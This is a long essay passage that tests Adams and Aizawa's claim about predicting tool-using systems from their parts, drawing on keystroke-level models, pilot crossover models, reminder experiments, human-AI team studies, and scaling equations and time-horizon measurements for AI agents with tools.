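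GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules, and the keystroke-level model is its simplest version. John and Kieras want such models to predict how people will use a system before anyone has built it. Designers must therefore take the operator times from earlier research and can't adjust them to fit the new system. This requirement is close to the test for additional laws proposed at the start.

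Card, Moran and Newell reported an error of about 21% in predicted times for individual tasks across ten systems, or about one second for a task predicted to take 5 seconds. The result supports Adams and Aizawa, because one set of operator times gives useful predictions for several systems without a new law for each.

An error of 21% leaves room for an additional law, but its size doesn't show whether there is one. Errors that come from chance differences between tasks should partly cancel out over a longer job. With four tasks of equal length and independent errors, the percentage error of the total would be about half as large (21% divided by the square root of 4). The error won't shrink this way if people are always slower than predicted with a particular kind of tool. Only this consistent kind of error would suggest that the parts interact in a way the model leaves out.

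The model can add up operator times because, as John and Kieras explain, GOMS models assume that the time for an operator doesn't depend on what the user did before. This would be false if, for example, people took longer to press delete after a difficult selection because they wanted to check it first. *CSC 428F/2514F Notes 21* (1997), a set of lecture notes, lists the other things the analyst has to supply, including the user's motor skills, the system's response times and the method the user will follow. The prediction covers only experts who make no mistakes, so it leaves out learning, errors and the discovery of new methods, which is where a tool seems most likely to change its user.

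We can time a key press or a computer's response directly, but we have to infer the pause for mental preparation from people's behaviour during a task. Some of the "laws of the mind" in the model therefore come from watching people use computers. This would be a problem for Adams and Aizawa if researchers needed a different value for the pause on every computer. But if they can estimate the pause on some systems and use it to predict times on others, it is reasonable to call it a fact about people.

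Some steps also overlap. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* contrasts the simple sum with CPM-GOMS, a more complex version that represents how a user's perceptual, mental and physical actions depend on one another. The total can still be calculated from the parts, as with the overlapping jobs described earlier.

### Controlling a moving machine

Flying a plane or steering a car involves continual corrections. In the laboratory version, called compensatory tracking, a person sees an error, such as a dot's distance from the centre of a screen, and moves a stick to keep it small while a disturbance keeps moving the dot. *A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models* (McRuer and Jex, 1967) describes models in which how the pilot responds depends on the machine. These models are a much harder test for Adams and Aizawa's view.

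Suppose that the error swings smoothly back and forth at a frequency of *ω* radians per second, where a full cycle is 2π radians. Engineers describe the person by a function *H*, which gives the size of the stick movements relative to the error and how far they lag behind it. A similar function *M* gives the machine's response to the stick. Since the output of the person is the input of the machine, we multiply the two functions to describe the whole chain from error to correction. According to the crossover model,

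*H* × *M* ≈ *ωc* · exp(−j*ωτ*) / (j*ω*)

for frequencies near *ωc*. Here *ωc* is a single quantity, the crossover frequency, at which the correction is exactly as large as the error. The symbol *τ* is the person's effective delay, and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of lags. Dividing by j*ω* makes fast swings smaller than slow ones and delays them by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). The term exp(−j*ωτ*) delays everything by *τ* seconds without changing its size.

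Take *ωc* = 4 radians per second and *τ* = 0.2 seconds, and consider two machines.

With the first machine, the position of the stick sets the speed of the dot, so that *M* = 2/(j*ω*). To satisfy the model, the person needs

*H* = 2 exp(−j*ωτ*).

The person moves the stick in proportion to the error, after a short delay. If an engineer made this machine twice as sensitive, with *M* = 4/(j*ω*), the person would have to move the stick half as far.

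With the second machine, the stick sets the acceleration of the dot, much as a thruster changes the speed of a spacecraft for as long as it fires. Now *M* = 2/(j*ω*)², and the person needs

*H* = 2j*ω* exp(−j*ωτ*).

Multiplying by j*ω* means responding to how fast the error is changing instead of to its size. The person has to begin slowing the dot before it reaches the centre, because otherwise it will shoot past. The two machines therefore require quite different behaviour, but in both cases the product is

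4 exp(−0.2j*ω*) / (j*ω*).

We can use this product to check whether the person will keep control. If a correction arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late and is at least as large as the error, it pushes the dot the wrong way, and the swings don't die out. At the crossover frequency, the correction is as large as the error, so what matters is how much more lag there would have to be:

1. Dividing by j*ω* causes a lag of 90 degrees.
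2. The delay causes a lag of *ωc* × *τ* = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, which is 0.8 × 180/π ≈ 46 degrees.
3. The total lag is about 136 degrees.
4. The phase margin, which is the amount left before 180 degrees, is about 44 degrees.

This margin would fall to zero if the person's delay rose from 0.2 to about 0.39 seconds at the same crossover frequency, since 4 × 0.39 radians is about 90 degrees.

Now suppose that we had measured the person only with the first machine, and assumed that they would respond to the second in the same way. Multiplying *H* = 2 exp(−j*ωτ*) by *M* = 2/(j*ω*)² gives

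4 exp(−j*ωτ*) / (j*ω*)².

The correction is now as large as the error at 2 radians per second. Dividing by j*ω* twice causes a lag of 180 degrees, and the delay adds another 2 × 0.2 radians, or 23 degrees. We would predict that the person loses control, with growing swings, but people who have practised can control machines like this because they learn to respond differently.

This is a good argument for a law that describes the person and machine together. The person's response changes with the machine, but the form of the product stays the same. The rule about the product can therefore give the right prediction for a new machine when measurements of the person with another machine give a completely wrong one. The rule also covers machines that work by very different physical means, as long as they respond to the stick in a similar way.

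But we can describe the same facts as a law of human adaptation. People adjust their responses until the error stays small and the swings die out, and a given machine and delay allow only a few ways to do this. On this view, the parts are the machine and a person who learns, and our mistake was to describe the person by one fixed response. If we know the machine's function *M* and the general rule by which people adapt, we can predict how they will respond to a machine that nobody has used yet. An engineer designing an automatic controller for the second machine would also make it anticipate.

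The second description seems better to me if we judge it by the test of predicting the whole from the parts.

Researchers can study how people adapt to some machines and then predict what they will do with others. But this reply creates two problems for Adams and Aizawa. First, the law of the mind they would need has to mention the machine, since it describes what people do to get the product right. Second, the law shows that people who use a wide range of machines have something interesting in common, which Adams and Aizawa thought unlikely.

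The model's form carries over better than its constants. People generally take longer to respond when they have to anticipate, so the second machine tends to have a longer delay and a lower crossover frequency. The model is also an approximation. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) reviews the evidence for linear models like this one, but also evidence that people sometimes act nonlinearly and discontinuously, for instance by making separate corrections instead of one smooth movement.

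How people steer also depends on what they can see. *Measuring and Modeling Driver Steering Behavior* (2017) distinguishes compensatory tracking from driving round a curve, and aims to extend the crossover model to curves. A driver who sees a bend coming can turn the wheel before there is any error to correct. The simple crossover model could therefore fit a driver in fog but not the same driver in the same car on a clear day.

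Researchers could also use a model of this kind for the test suggested earlier of the malfunctioning-mouse experiment by Dotov and colleagues.

### Deciding when to use a reminder

People also have to decide whether to use a tool at all. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for using an object or an action to reduce the mental work of a task, for instance by setting an alarm instead of trying to remember an appointment. *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert et al., 2020) tested whether people do this as often as they should.

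Participants dragged numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on a screen, but had to remember to drag a few to a different side. They could set a reminder by moving such a circle next to its correct side at the start. Before each round, they chose between relying on memory, for 10 points per remembered circle, and using reminders, for fewer points.

The best choice depends on how accurate someone is with and without reminders. If they remember a fraction *p* of the circles unaided and a fraction *q* with reminders, the two options are equally good when reminders pay

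10 × *p*/*q* points.

For example, someone who remembers 57% of circles unaided and 95% with reminders should be indifferent between earning 10 points per remembered circle unaided and 6 points with reminders, since both average about 5.7 points per circle. If they still choose reminders at 5 points, they average 4.75 points per circle instead of 5.7.

Gilbert and colleagues found that people chose reminders too often, even when they had a financial incentive to choose well. The bias was fairly stable in each person over time, and it was larger in people who underestimated their memory more. The bias disappeared when the researchers advised participants which option was likely to earn them more.

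This kind of result could have counted against Adams and Aizawa's view. If we measured people's memory and how well the reminders worked, and assumed that people try to earn as many points as possible, our predictions would consistently be wrong in the same direction. Gray and Fu's experiment suggests a simple rule, that people use whichever source is faster, but this wouldn't explain the result either, because the participants were giving up points.

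However, the missing factor seems to be a fact about the person. We can ask people how much they expect to remember before we offer them any reminders, and use their answers to improve the prediction. Underconfidence may not be the whole explanation. *Excessive Use of Reminders* (Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert, 2020) found that the bias was smaller, but still present, in people whose pay depended on their performance. This suggests that people also use reminders to avoid effort, but psychologists can study a person's dislike of mental effort without reminders too. A careless account of the person and the tool would therefore miss the regularity found in these experiments, but a good account of each may be enough to explain it.

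### People working with AI

Unlike a reminder, which only returns what its owner put into it, an AI system can give an answer of its own, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

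People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

We can't work out the combined accuracy from the separate ones without knowing what happens when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose that the person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, that their mistakes are independent, and that the person accepts any answer they agree on. If the person settles a fraction *s* of the cases where exactly one of them is right correctly, the combined accuracy is

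*pq* + *s*[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

For the birds, the person and the AI are both right in about 59% of cases, and exactly one is right in about 36%. To reach 90% accuracy, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one was right. For the hotel reviews, both are right in about 40% of cases and exactly one in about 48%, so people must have picked the right answer in only about 60% of the latter. The AI was right in 69% of those cases, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

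The independence assumption is probably false, since some pictures are hard for everyone, so these figures are rough. We could predict the combined result from separate facts about the person and the AI if we could estimate *s* from how well people judge their own answers when they work alone. But if *s* depended on how this particular AI worded its advice, or on how long the person had worked with it, we would have to study the two together, at least until we found a more general rule. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which is the case, because most experiments report the accuracy of the combination but not how each disagreement ended.

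The experiments in the meta-analysis also date from 2020 to 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks with software tools. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

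A follow-up that METR described in February 2026 estimated a speedup instead of a slowdown. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR warned that the estimates were unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true benefit was larger than estimated.

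The 19% slowdown therefore applied to certain developers using early-2025 tools, and nobody should have treated it as a law about programmers and AI. The change could have come from better models, better software around them, or what the developers had learned about using both. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give the same developers old and new tools in the same period, which becomes harder once people refuse to go back to the old ones.

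## Equations fitted to AI agents, and whether they survive a change of tools

Adams and Aizawa wrote about people, so we must restate their claim before testing it on AI agents. The nearest equivalent is that only the model's regularities and the tools' code govern a model with tools. We must also count the harness as a part, because it controls what the model sees and how its requests reach the tools.

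This claim is in some ways easier to test than the original. An engineer can read a tool's code and run the tool without the model. The engineer can also give different tools to identical copies of a model, whereas a person who tries one calculator brings that experience to the next. But the model's own regularities are harder to identify, because developers now train many models on examples of tool use. Studying such a model without tools would miss much of what it has learned.

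### A scaling law for the variety of tools

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, asked which training data best teaches a model to use unfamiliar tools. The team, at Apple, needed a large supply of tools whose variety it could control, so it had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write them. For each of 64 imaginary apps, covering areas such as shopping, music, finance and messaging, Gemini produced

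1. a list of things a user might want to do, such as returning an item;
2. a format for the app's database, with entries for customers, products, orders and so on;
3. a set of Python functions that read or change the database, which serve as the app's APIs.

The 64 apps had 10,472 APIs in total. Gemini then wrote tasks for each app. Each task had an instruction, a starting database, a program to check whether an agent had followed the instruction, and a sample solution. The researchers threw out any task that the checking program counted as done at the start, or that the sample solution failed to complete.

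The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python. It can list the apps, list the functions in an app and look up a function's documentation, so it doesn't need to know any tool in advance. It fails if it hasn't declared the task complete within 32 steps.

To produce examples, the researchers let a strong model, GLM-5.2, attempt each task up to four times and kept its first success. They then trained smaller Qwen3.5 models to imitate these successes. The smaller models had 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 tasks and tested them on newly written apps and on AppWorld, a separate benchmark with 457 APIs in nine apps. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the model's score before this training and 1 is the best score any trained model reached.

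Their equation for the score *P* is

*P* = σ(*c*₀ + *c*₁ log₂(*A* × *S* × *D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ log₂ *T*)^*ν*,

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and

- *A* is the number of apps;
- *T* is the number of instructions for each app;
- *S* is the number of different starting databases for each instruction;
- *D* is the amount of data in each database, where 1 means only what the task requires and higher values add irrelevant records;
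- *c*₀, *c*₁, *b*₀, *b*₁ and *ν* are constants that the researchers estimated separately for each size of model.

The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the number of apps, the number of databases and the amount of irrelevant data. The second is how close the model gets to that ceiling, and this depends on the number of instructions per app.

Szot and colleagues compared this equation with a simpler one that uses only the total number of tasks, *N* = *A* × *T* × *S*. They fitted both to the training runs that used less computing power and tested them on the held-out top quarter, which used up to 16 times as much as any run in the fit. The full equation was wrong by 0.0285 on average and the simpler one by 0.1706. The full equation's average error ranged from 0.004 for the smallest models to 0.051 for those with 4 billion parameters.

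This held-out test succeeded, but against a weak baseline. The same number of tasks can cover 8 apps or 64, so no curve based on *N* alone could fit both cases if the number of apps matters at all.

### Two training sets of the same size

The researchers also trained models on two sets of 32,768 tasks. The narrow set had *A* = 32, *T* = 1,024, *S* = 1 and *D* = 2, and the broad set had *A* = 64, *T* = 128, *S* = 4 and *D* = 4. The simpler equation gives the same prediction for both because they have the same value of *A* × *T* × *S*.

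The full equation doesn't. With the published constants for 9 billion parameters (*c*₀ = −0.25, *c*₁ = 0.236, *b*₀ = −0.41, *b*₁ = 0.495 and *ν* = 1.46), we get

narrow: σ(−0.25 + 0.236 × 6) × σ(−0.41 + 0.495 × 10)^1.46 ≈ 0.76 × 0.98 ≈ 0.75

broad: σ(−0.25 + 0.236 × 10) × σ(−0.41 + 0.495 × 7)^1.46 ≈ 0.89 × 0.93 ≈ 0.83.

With the broad set, the model has fewer instructions per app and stays further below its ceiling, but that ceiling is so much higher that the model should still do better.

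This table shows the measured success rates (%) on AppWorld's harder tasks, the newly written apps, and two benchmarks that the researchers didn't use to fit the equation (ASTRA-Bench and BFCL). Each cell gives the rate for the narrow set first, then the broad set.

| Benchmark | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 38.4 → 45.0 | 53.0 → 56.2 | 73.8 → 74.1 |
| New apps | 51.3 → 56.0 | 56.0 → 63.0 | 64.0 → 68.0 |
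| ASTRA-Bench | 71.1 → 72.3 | 74.2 → 75.5 | 77.3 → 79.3 |
| BFCL | 44.9 → 48.8 | 47.5 → 49.9 | 59.6 → 61.5 |

The broad set did better in all twelve comparisons, but the two sets almost tied on AppWorld with the largest model. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, or about one task out of 417. The equation predicts a smaller gain for this model than for the smaller ones. With its constants, it predicts about 0.93 for the narrow set and 0.96 for the broad one.

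An equation for an average score can also reveal little about a particular tool. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the broad set instead of the narrow one, its score on the new messaging app rose from 51% to 74%, but its score on the new finance app fell from 60% to 36%. Each app had only 25 tasks, so some of this difference may be due to chance. The largest model scored 80.2% on ASTRA-Bench before any of this training and slightly less after training on either set.

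### What the equation means for the "motley" argument

Adams and Aizawa expected the variety of tools to prevent interesting regularities. This equation includes that variety as a variable, and greater variety leads to better performance with unfamiliar tools. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 26.4% of AppWorld's harder tasks before training and 56.2% after training on the broad set, which did not include AppWorld's apps. What it learned from some tools therefore carried over to others, as we would want from a group of tools that supports predictions.

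The number of examples alone doesn't explain this. Szot and colleagues also trained models on an NVIDIA collection of about 335,000 examples of agents using simulated tools, roughly ten times as many as in the broad set. After that training, the model with 9 billion parameters solved only 20.8% of the AppWorld tasks, fewer than before. The NVIDIA examples were also simpler and shorter, so we can't attribute the whole difference to variety.

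The two sets of 32,768 tasks don't isolate the variety of tools either. The product *A* × *S* × *D* is 64 for the narrow set and 1,024 for the broad one, a difference of four doublings, only one of which is in the number of apps. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison that kept *S* at 1 and *D* at 2 and spread a fixed number of tasks over different numbers of apps. The model with 9 billion parameters did best with 8 apps when there were 64 to 512 tasks, and clearly did best with 64 apps when there were 4,096 or more.

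However, these tools are very similar to one another. They are all Python functions with the same style of documentation, and Gemini had to build every one of them from four database operations (create, read, update and delete). The agent even reached the tools in the other benchmarks through the same lookup functions. The result is therefore a regularity for one class of tools. It is good evidence that some generalisation is possible even when the list of tools is open-ended, but it doesn't show that one law covers all software.

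The equation also predicts the outcome of training, not what a trained agent will do with a new tool. A follower of Adams and Aizawa could therefore call it a law of how models learn. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built a research agent called AgentFounder at Alibaba, provide some support for this. They report that its average score rose steadily as they added training data made without any new tool calls. For example, a model wrote a plan and the first request it would send, but nobody ran the request. They later trained AgentFounder on records of agents at work, but it still seems that a model can learn a good deal about using tools before any tool responds to it.

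So far, we can't use the equation's constants to learn about models in general, as we should be able to if it is a law of how models learn. The exponent *ν* is 20 for the smallest model, 1.67 and 1.46 for the next two, and 0.05 for the largest, so nobody could use these values to guess the constants for a model with 70 billion parameters. The form of the equation still holds when the model changes, but the constants have to be measured again.

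We know less about whether the equation holds when the tools change. The held-out runs used more computing power but the same two benchmarks as the fit. Results on ASTRA-Bench and BFCL match the equation's ranking of the two training sets, but Szot and colleagues give no numerical predictions for these benchmarks. They also warn that the equation may not hold for data from another source. They checked one trend with SimSAT, a collection with 50 apps in which a language model generates the tools' replies. With up to 512 tasks, training on 32 apps generally gave worse results than training on 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps gave better results than 16. This supports the claim that the variety of apps matters more as the number of tasks grows, but it doesn't confirm the equation.

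### One agent or a team

Researchers have had less success with equations for models that they use as they find them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict how well AI agents do alone and in teams. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joins together;
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results;
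- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another;
- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some direct messages between agents.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of a model, one of these five architectures and a benchmark, giving each architecture the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Averaged over all combinations, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference, but the effect varied by benchmark. On questions for financial analysts, single agents averaged 34.9% and centralised teams 63.1%, because different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. On a Minecraft crafting benchmark, where the steps must be done in order, single agents averaged 56.8% and independent teams 17.0%.

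Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation with 20 parameters. Its variables include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, a single agent's score on the task, and measures of how much the agents communicate. They cross-validated the equation by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the results and testing it on the rest. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.373), and the standard deviation of its errors was still about 79% of that of the scores (the square root of 1 − 0.373).

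Most of this predictive power comes from three variables: the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. With these alone, *R*² was 0.360. The other 16 parameters added 0.013, much less than the variation in the result between parts of the data (a standard deviation of 0.170). The full equation also has the worst AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, of the four equations Kim and colleagues compare. Its AIC is −236.3, against −238.8 for the simplest equation, and lower values are better. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the full equation as the best by this measure.

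The equation was better at choosing an architecture than at predicting how well it would perform. It picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for an equation based on capability alone. An equation can rank architectures correctly even if it underestimates the performance of every one by 15 points.

But the equation didn't predict the best setup for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash in a web-browsing benchmark. All three scored 75 on the capability index, just above the range of 42 to 71 for the models used to fit the equation. The equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was best for none. It also predicted that each model would score 52% alone, but they scored 45%, 36% and 34%.

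### Which effects held up

The equation is least reliable on the effects of tools, because the 260 results cover only six tool counts (2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 16), one for each benchmark. In the fitted equation, more tools are associated with higher scores. This is weak evidence that adding tools helps, because the benchmark with 16 tools consists of office tasks and differs from the others in many ways. Measuring the effect of the number of tools would require adding and removing tools within one benchmark, much as Szot and colleagues varied the number of apps.

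Kim and colleagues tested 19 effects and made two corrections. The first allowed for the fact that, among so many effects, a few are likely to look real by chance. Three effects remained statistically significant after it: the number of tools, the single agent's score, and an interaction in which the effect of efficiency depends on the number of tools. The second correction allowed for the results coming from only six benchmarks. Of the three effects, only the single agent's score was still significant after this correction too. The *p*-value for the number of tools (the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect) rose from below 0.001 to 0.172.

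The effect that survived both corrections isn't very interesting. It means that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. Kim and colleagues take it to confirm "capability saturation", the idea that teams stop helping once a single agent is good enough. But another term in their equation represents that idea. Leaving aside the terms for particular architectures, a larger team changes the predicted score in proportion to

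0.040 − 0.236*s*,

where *s* is how many standard deviations the single agent's score is above average. This becomes negative when *s* exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The interaction in this formula survived neither correction. Its *p*-value was 0.084 after the first and 0.105 after the second. The threshold has some more direct support, since it gave the right answer in about 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks that the researchers added later.

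Another effect weakened when those benchmarks added more kinds of task. On the original four, communication overhead seemed to grow with the number of tools, with a coefficient of −0.162 and a *p*-value below 0.001. On all six, the coefficient shrank to −0.033 and was no longer significant.

Kim and colleagues also report a much tighter fit, an *R*² of 0.974, between the number of agents *n* and the number of turns they take:

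turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The equation gives about 24 turns for three agents, but three independent agents took 11.4 on average and three that debated took 26.1. The researchers fitted the equation to averages for whole architectures, which hides most of the variation, so a close fit can make the relationship look more dependable than it is.

### When the model and the harness interact

The architecture of a team of agents is part of the harness, and other parts can also affect performance. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles in one harness and 95% in another that better manages what the model keeps in its context during a long session. The model then has at least two scores on the same puzzles, depending on the harness.

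Two such scores would show that the harness matters, but not whether it matters equally for every model. If every model gained 35 points from the second harness, the effects of the model and the harness would be separate, and we could measure the gain once and add it to any model's score. If the gain depends on the model, the two effects interact.

Kim and colleagues, for example, report results for nine models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Their table divides the models by whether they solved more or less than 45% of the tasks when working alone, and gives the average for each group.

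| Models | Single agent | Centralised team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three below 45% | 20.0% | 36.7% | +16.7 points |
| Six above 45% | 68.3% | 57.5% | −10.8 points |

If the effects were separate, the team would add 16.7 points for both the weaker and the stronger models, and the stronger models would reach 85.0%. They reached 57.5%, so the interaction is 27.5 points. The pattern is partly similar on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The weaker models averaged 24.2% both alone and in a centralised team, but the stronger ones fell from 55% alone to 35% in the team.

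We shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark. Grouping the models by their solo scores also exaggerates the pattern, because a model that did badly alone by chance is more likely to land in the lower group and then to look better in a team.

Whether two effects interact can also depend on the scale used to measure success. Suppose a better harness raises one model's success rate from 50% to 75% and another's from 90% to 96.4%. The gains differ in percentage points (25 and 6.4), but the odds of success triple for both models, from 1:1 to 3:1 and from 9:1 to 27:1, so the effects interact on the percentage scale but not on the odds scale. No change of scale could remove the interaction in the SWE-bench table, because one group's scores rose and the other's fell.

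Studying agents takes more measurements when a model's effect depends on the architecture it is used in. Suppose we have nine models and five architectures. If the effects of model and architecture were separate, we could test one model in all five architectures and the other eight in one architecture each, for a total of 13 measurements. If any model could interact with any architecture, we would need to test all 45 combinations.

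An interaction may be predictable from the properties of the things that interact, so finding one does not establish an additional law. Suppose there are two locks, each with its own key. The effect of changing the key depends on the lock, yet a locksmith could predict all four results from the shapes of the keys and locks without trying any of them. The Gemma-3 model's never calling its calculator under instructions written for Qwen3 is also an interaction, and we might have predicted it if we had known how Gemma-3 responds to different styles of instruction. Similarly, if the 45% threshold is real, we can predict at least roughly whether a team will help a model from the model's score alone.

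### Tools that change while agents are using them

The simulated apps in the Apple study change only when an agent changes their data. With real services, a company can rename a parameter, withdraw a function or alter the order of its search results, so an agent that worked yesterday may fail today even though nobody has changed the model or the harness.

The models in a study can also become unavailable, because researchers often reach them through APIs. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues couldn't run it on the two benchmarks they added. Their agents could also search the web through a commercial service, which means someone who repeated the financial questions now with the same model and harness could get different pages, and perhaps different scores.

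Some changes to tools should do little harm. In the Apple study, the agent was told to read a function's documentation before using it. If a company renames a function and updates the documentation, such an agent can treat it much like any other unfamiliar tool. The agent is more likely to fail if the function's behavior changes but the documentation doesn't.

An engineer can sometimes predict the effect of a change in tools without running the model, from how the harness and the tools work. The harness in the Apple study cuts off each reply after 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a new version of an API returns longer replies, and the record that the agent needs moves from position 1,900 to position 2,300, the agent won't see it unless it makes a different request. Whether the agent notices the cut and narrows its request depends on the model, and we could measure this with other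 tools. BFCL includes tasks of this kind, with missing functions, missing parameters and long replies.

In Woodward's terms, a rule that includes reply length as a variable could still hold for the new version, just as the lever equation holds for a longer handle. A rule that gives only an agent's success rate with a certain service will need to be reported with a date. To find out why such a rule has failed, researchers could keep a frozen copy of the service and run the same agent on the copy and the live version. If the agent does worse only on the live version, the service has changed. If it does equally badly on both, the cause is probably in the model or the harness.

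### A law for all models

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025) makes a more ambitious claim, that a single mathematical regularity may hold across different models and different prompts. It borrows the idea of detailed balance from physics. Suppose that a system moves at random between states, that *p*(*i*) is how often it is in state *i* in the long run, and that *P*(*i* → *j*) is the chance that it moves from *i* to *j* in one step. Detailed balance means that

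*p*(*i*) × *P*(*i* → *j*) = *p*(*j*) × *P*(*j* → *i*)

for every pair of states, so that moves in each direction occur equally often.

This has testable consequences. If moving from A to B is 4 times as likely as moving back, and moving from B to C is twice as likely as moving back, then moving from A to C must be 8 times as likely as moving from C to A. We can then assign each state a number that works like a height, and the system tends to move downhill. The researchers measured how often models moved between states and report evidence "consistent with a tendency toward detailed balance". They suggest that models learn these heights, or potential functions, instead of sets of rules and strategies.

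But the paper's abstract describes the claim as one about moves between states that a language model generates, and doesn't mention tools or APIs. If the claim is right, it gives us a regularity of models, which is one of the parts that a follower of Adams and Aizawa already accepts.

Detailed balance would also be hard to extend to agents with tools. Suppose an agent can move from state *i*, before it sends an email, to state *j*, after it sends it, and nothing can unsend the email. Then *P*(*j* → *i*) is zero, and the equation can hold only if *p*(*i*) is zero, meaning that in the long run the agent is never in the state before the email. Refunding a payment doesn't return the agent to its earlier state either, because the account now shows two transactions. More than half of the APIs in the Apple study change something in a database. Detailed balance can't describe an agent whose actions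 are irreversible, though it might describe how a model revises its own drafts.

### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these studies tests whether the behaviour of an agent with tools follows from its parts. Szot and colleagues used one harness throughout, and Kim and colleagues didn't vary the tools within a benchmark. A better experiment would vary the models, the harnesses and the tools together, and the researchers would make their predictions before they saw the results. It might go like this:

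1. Choose six models, four harnesses and five sets of tools that do the same jobs in different ways, which makes 120 combinations. The sets should differ in features that one can measure, such as the number of functions, the length of replies and the way they report errors.
2. Study the parts separately. Run the tools from ordinary programs. Use a different set of practice tools to measure how often each model picks the right function, writes a valid request and recovers from an error. Record the limits that each harness imposes.
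3. Use these measurements to predict the success rate of every combination, and publish the predictions.
4. Run all the combinations for four of the five sets of tools, and look for a pattern in the errors of the predictions. If there is one, fit an equation to it.
5. Use this equation to correct the predictions for the fifth set, and then run those combinations.

With 400 attempts per combination, the measured success rates would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true ones. That makes 48,000 attempts in total, far fewer than the 1.8 million Szot and colleagues used to evaluate their models. The researchers could then repeat the last two steps, leaving out one harness instead of one set of tools.

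If the predictions from the parts were wrong by no more than chance would explain, Adams and Aizawa's claim would hold for these agents. If they were wrong in a regular way, and the equation from the first four sets corrected them for the fifth, we would have a good candidate for an additional law. Its critics would then have to find something about the models, harnesses or tools that the separate studies had missed. If the errors followed no pattern that carried over to the fifth set, there would be no additional law to find in these data, but the parts wouldn't be enough for prediction either, and engineers would have to test each new combination.

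## Predicting success on longer tasks

The equations fitted by Szot, Kim and their colleagues predict an agent's average score on a benchmark. Predicting whether an agent will succeed at a two-day job is harder, because most benchmark tasks are much shorter. If success fell with the length of a task in a regular way, we could test agents on short tasks and predict how they would do on long ones.

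### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, which ran the trials with software developers described earlier, has tried to find this regularity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score as a success or a failure.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. If there are no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
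3. It runs an AI agent on each task several times and records how often the agent succeeds.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success *p* to the length of the task *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The constant *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

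For example, METR (2026) gave a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in a March note on its statistical methods. The 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so *β* was about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. These people are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract, so an expert who knew the project would often need less time.

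### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows the doubling times in days.

| Models included | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
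| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the 196-day figure for the larger suite is partly based on old measurements.

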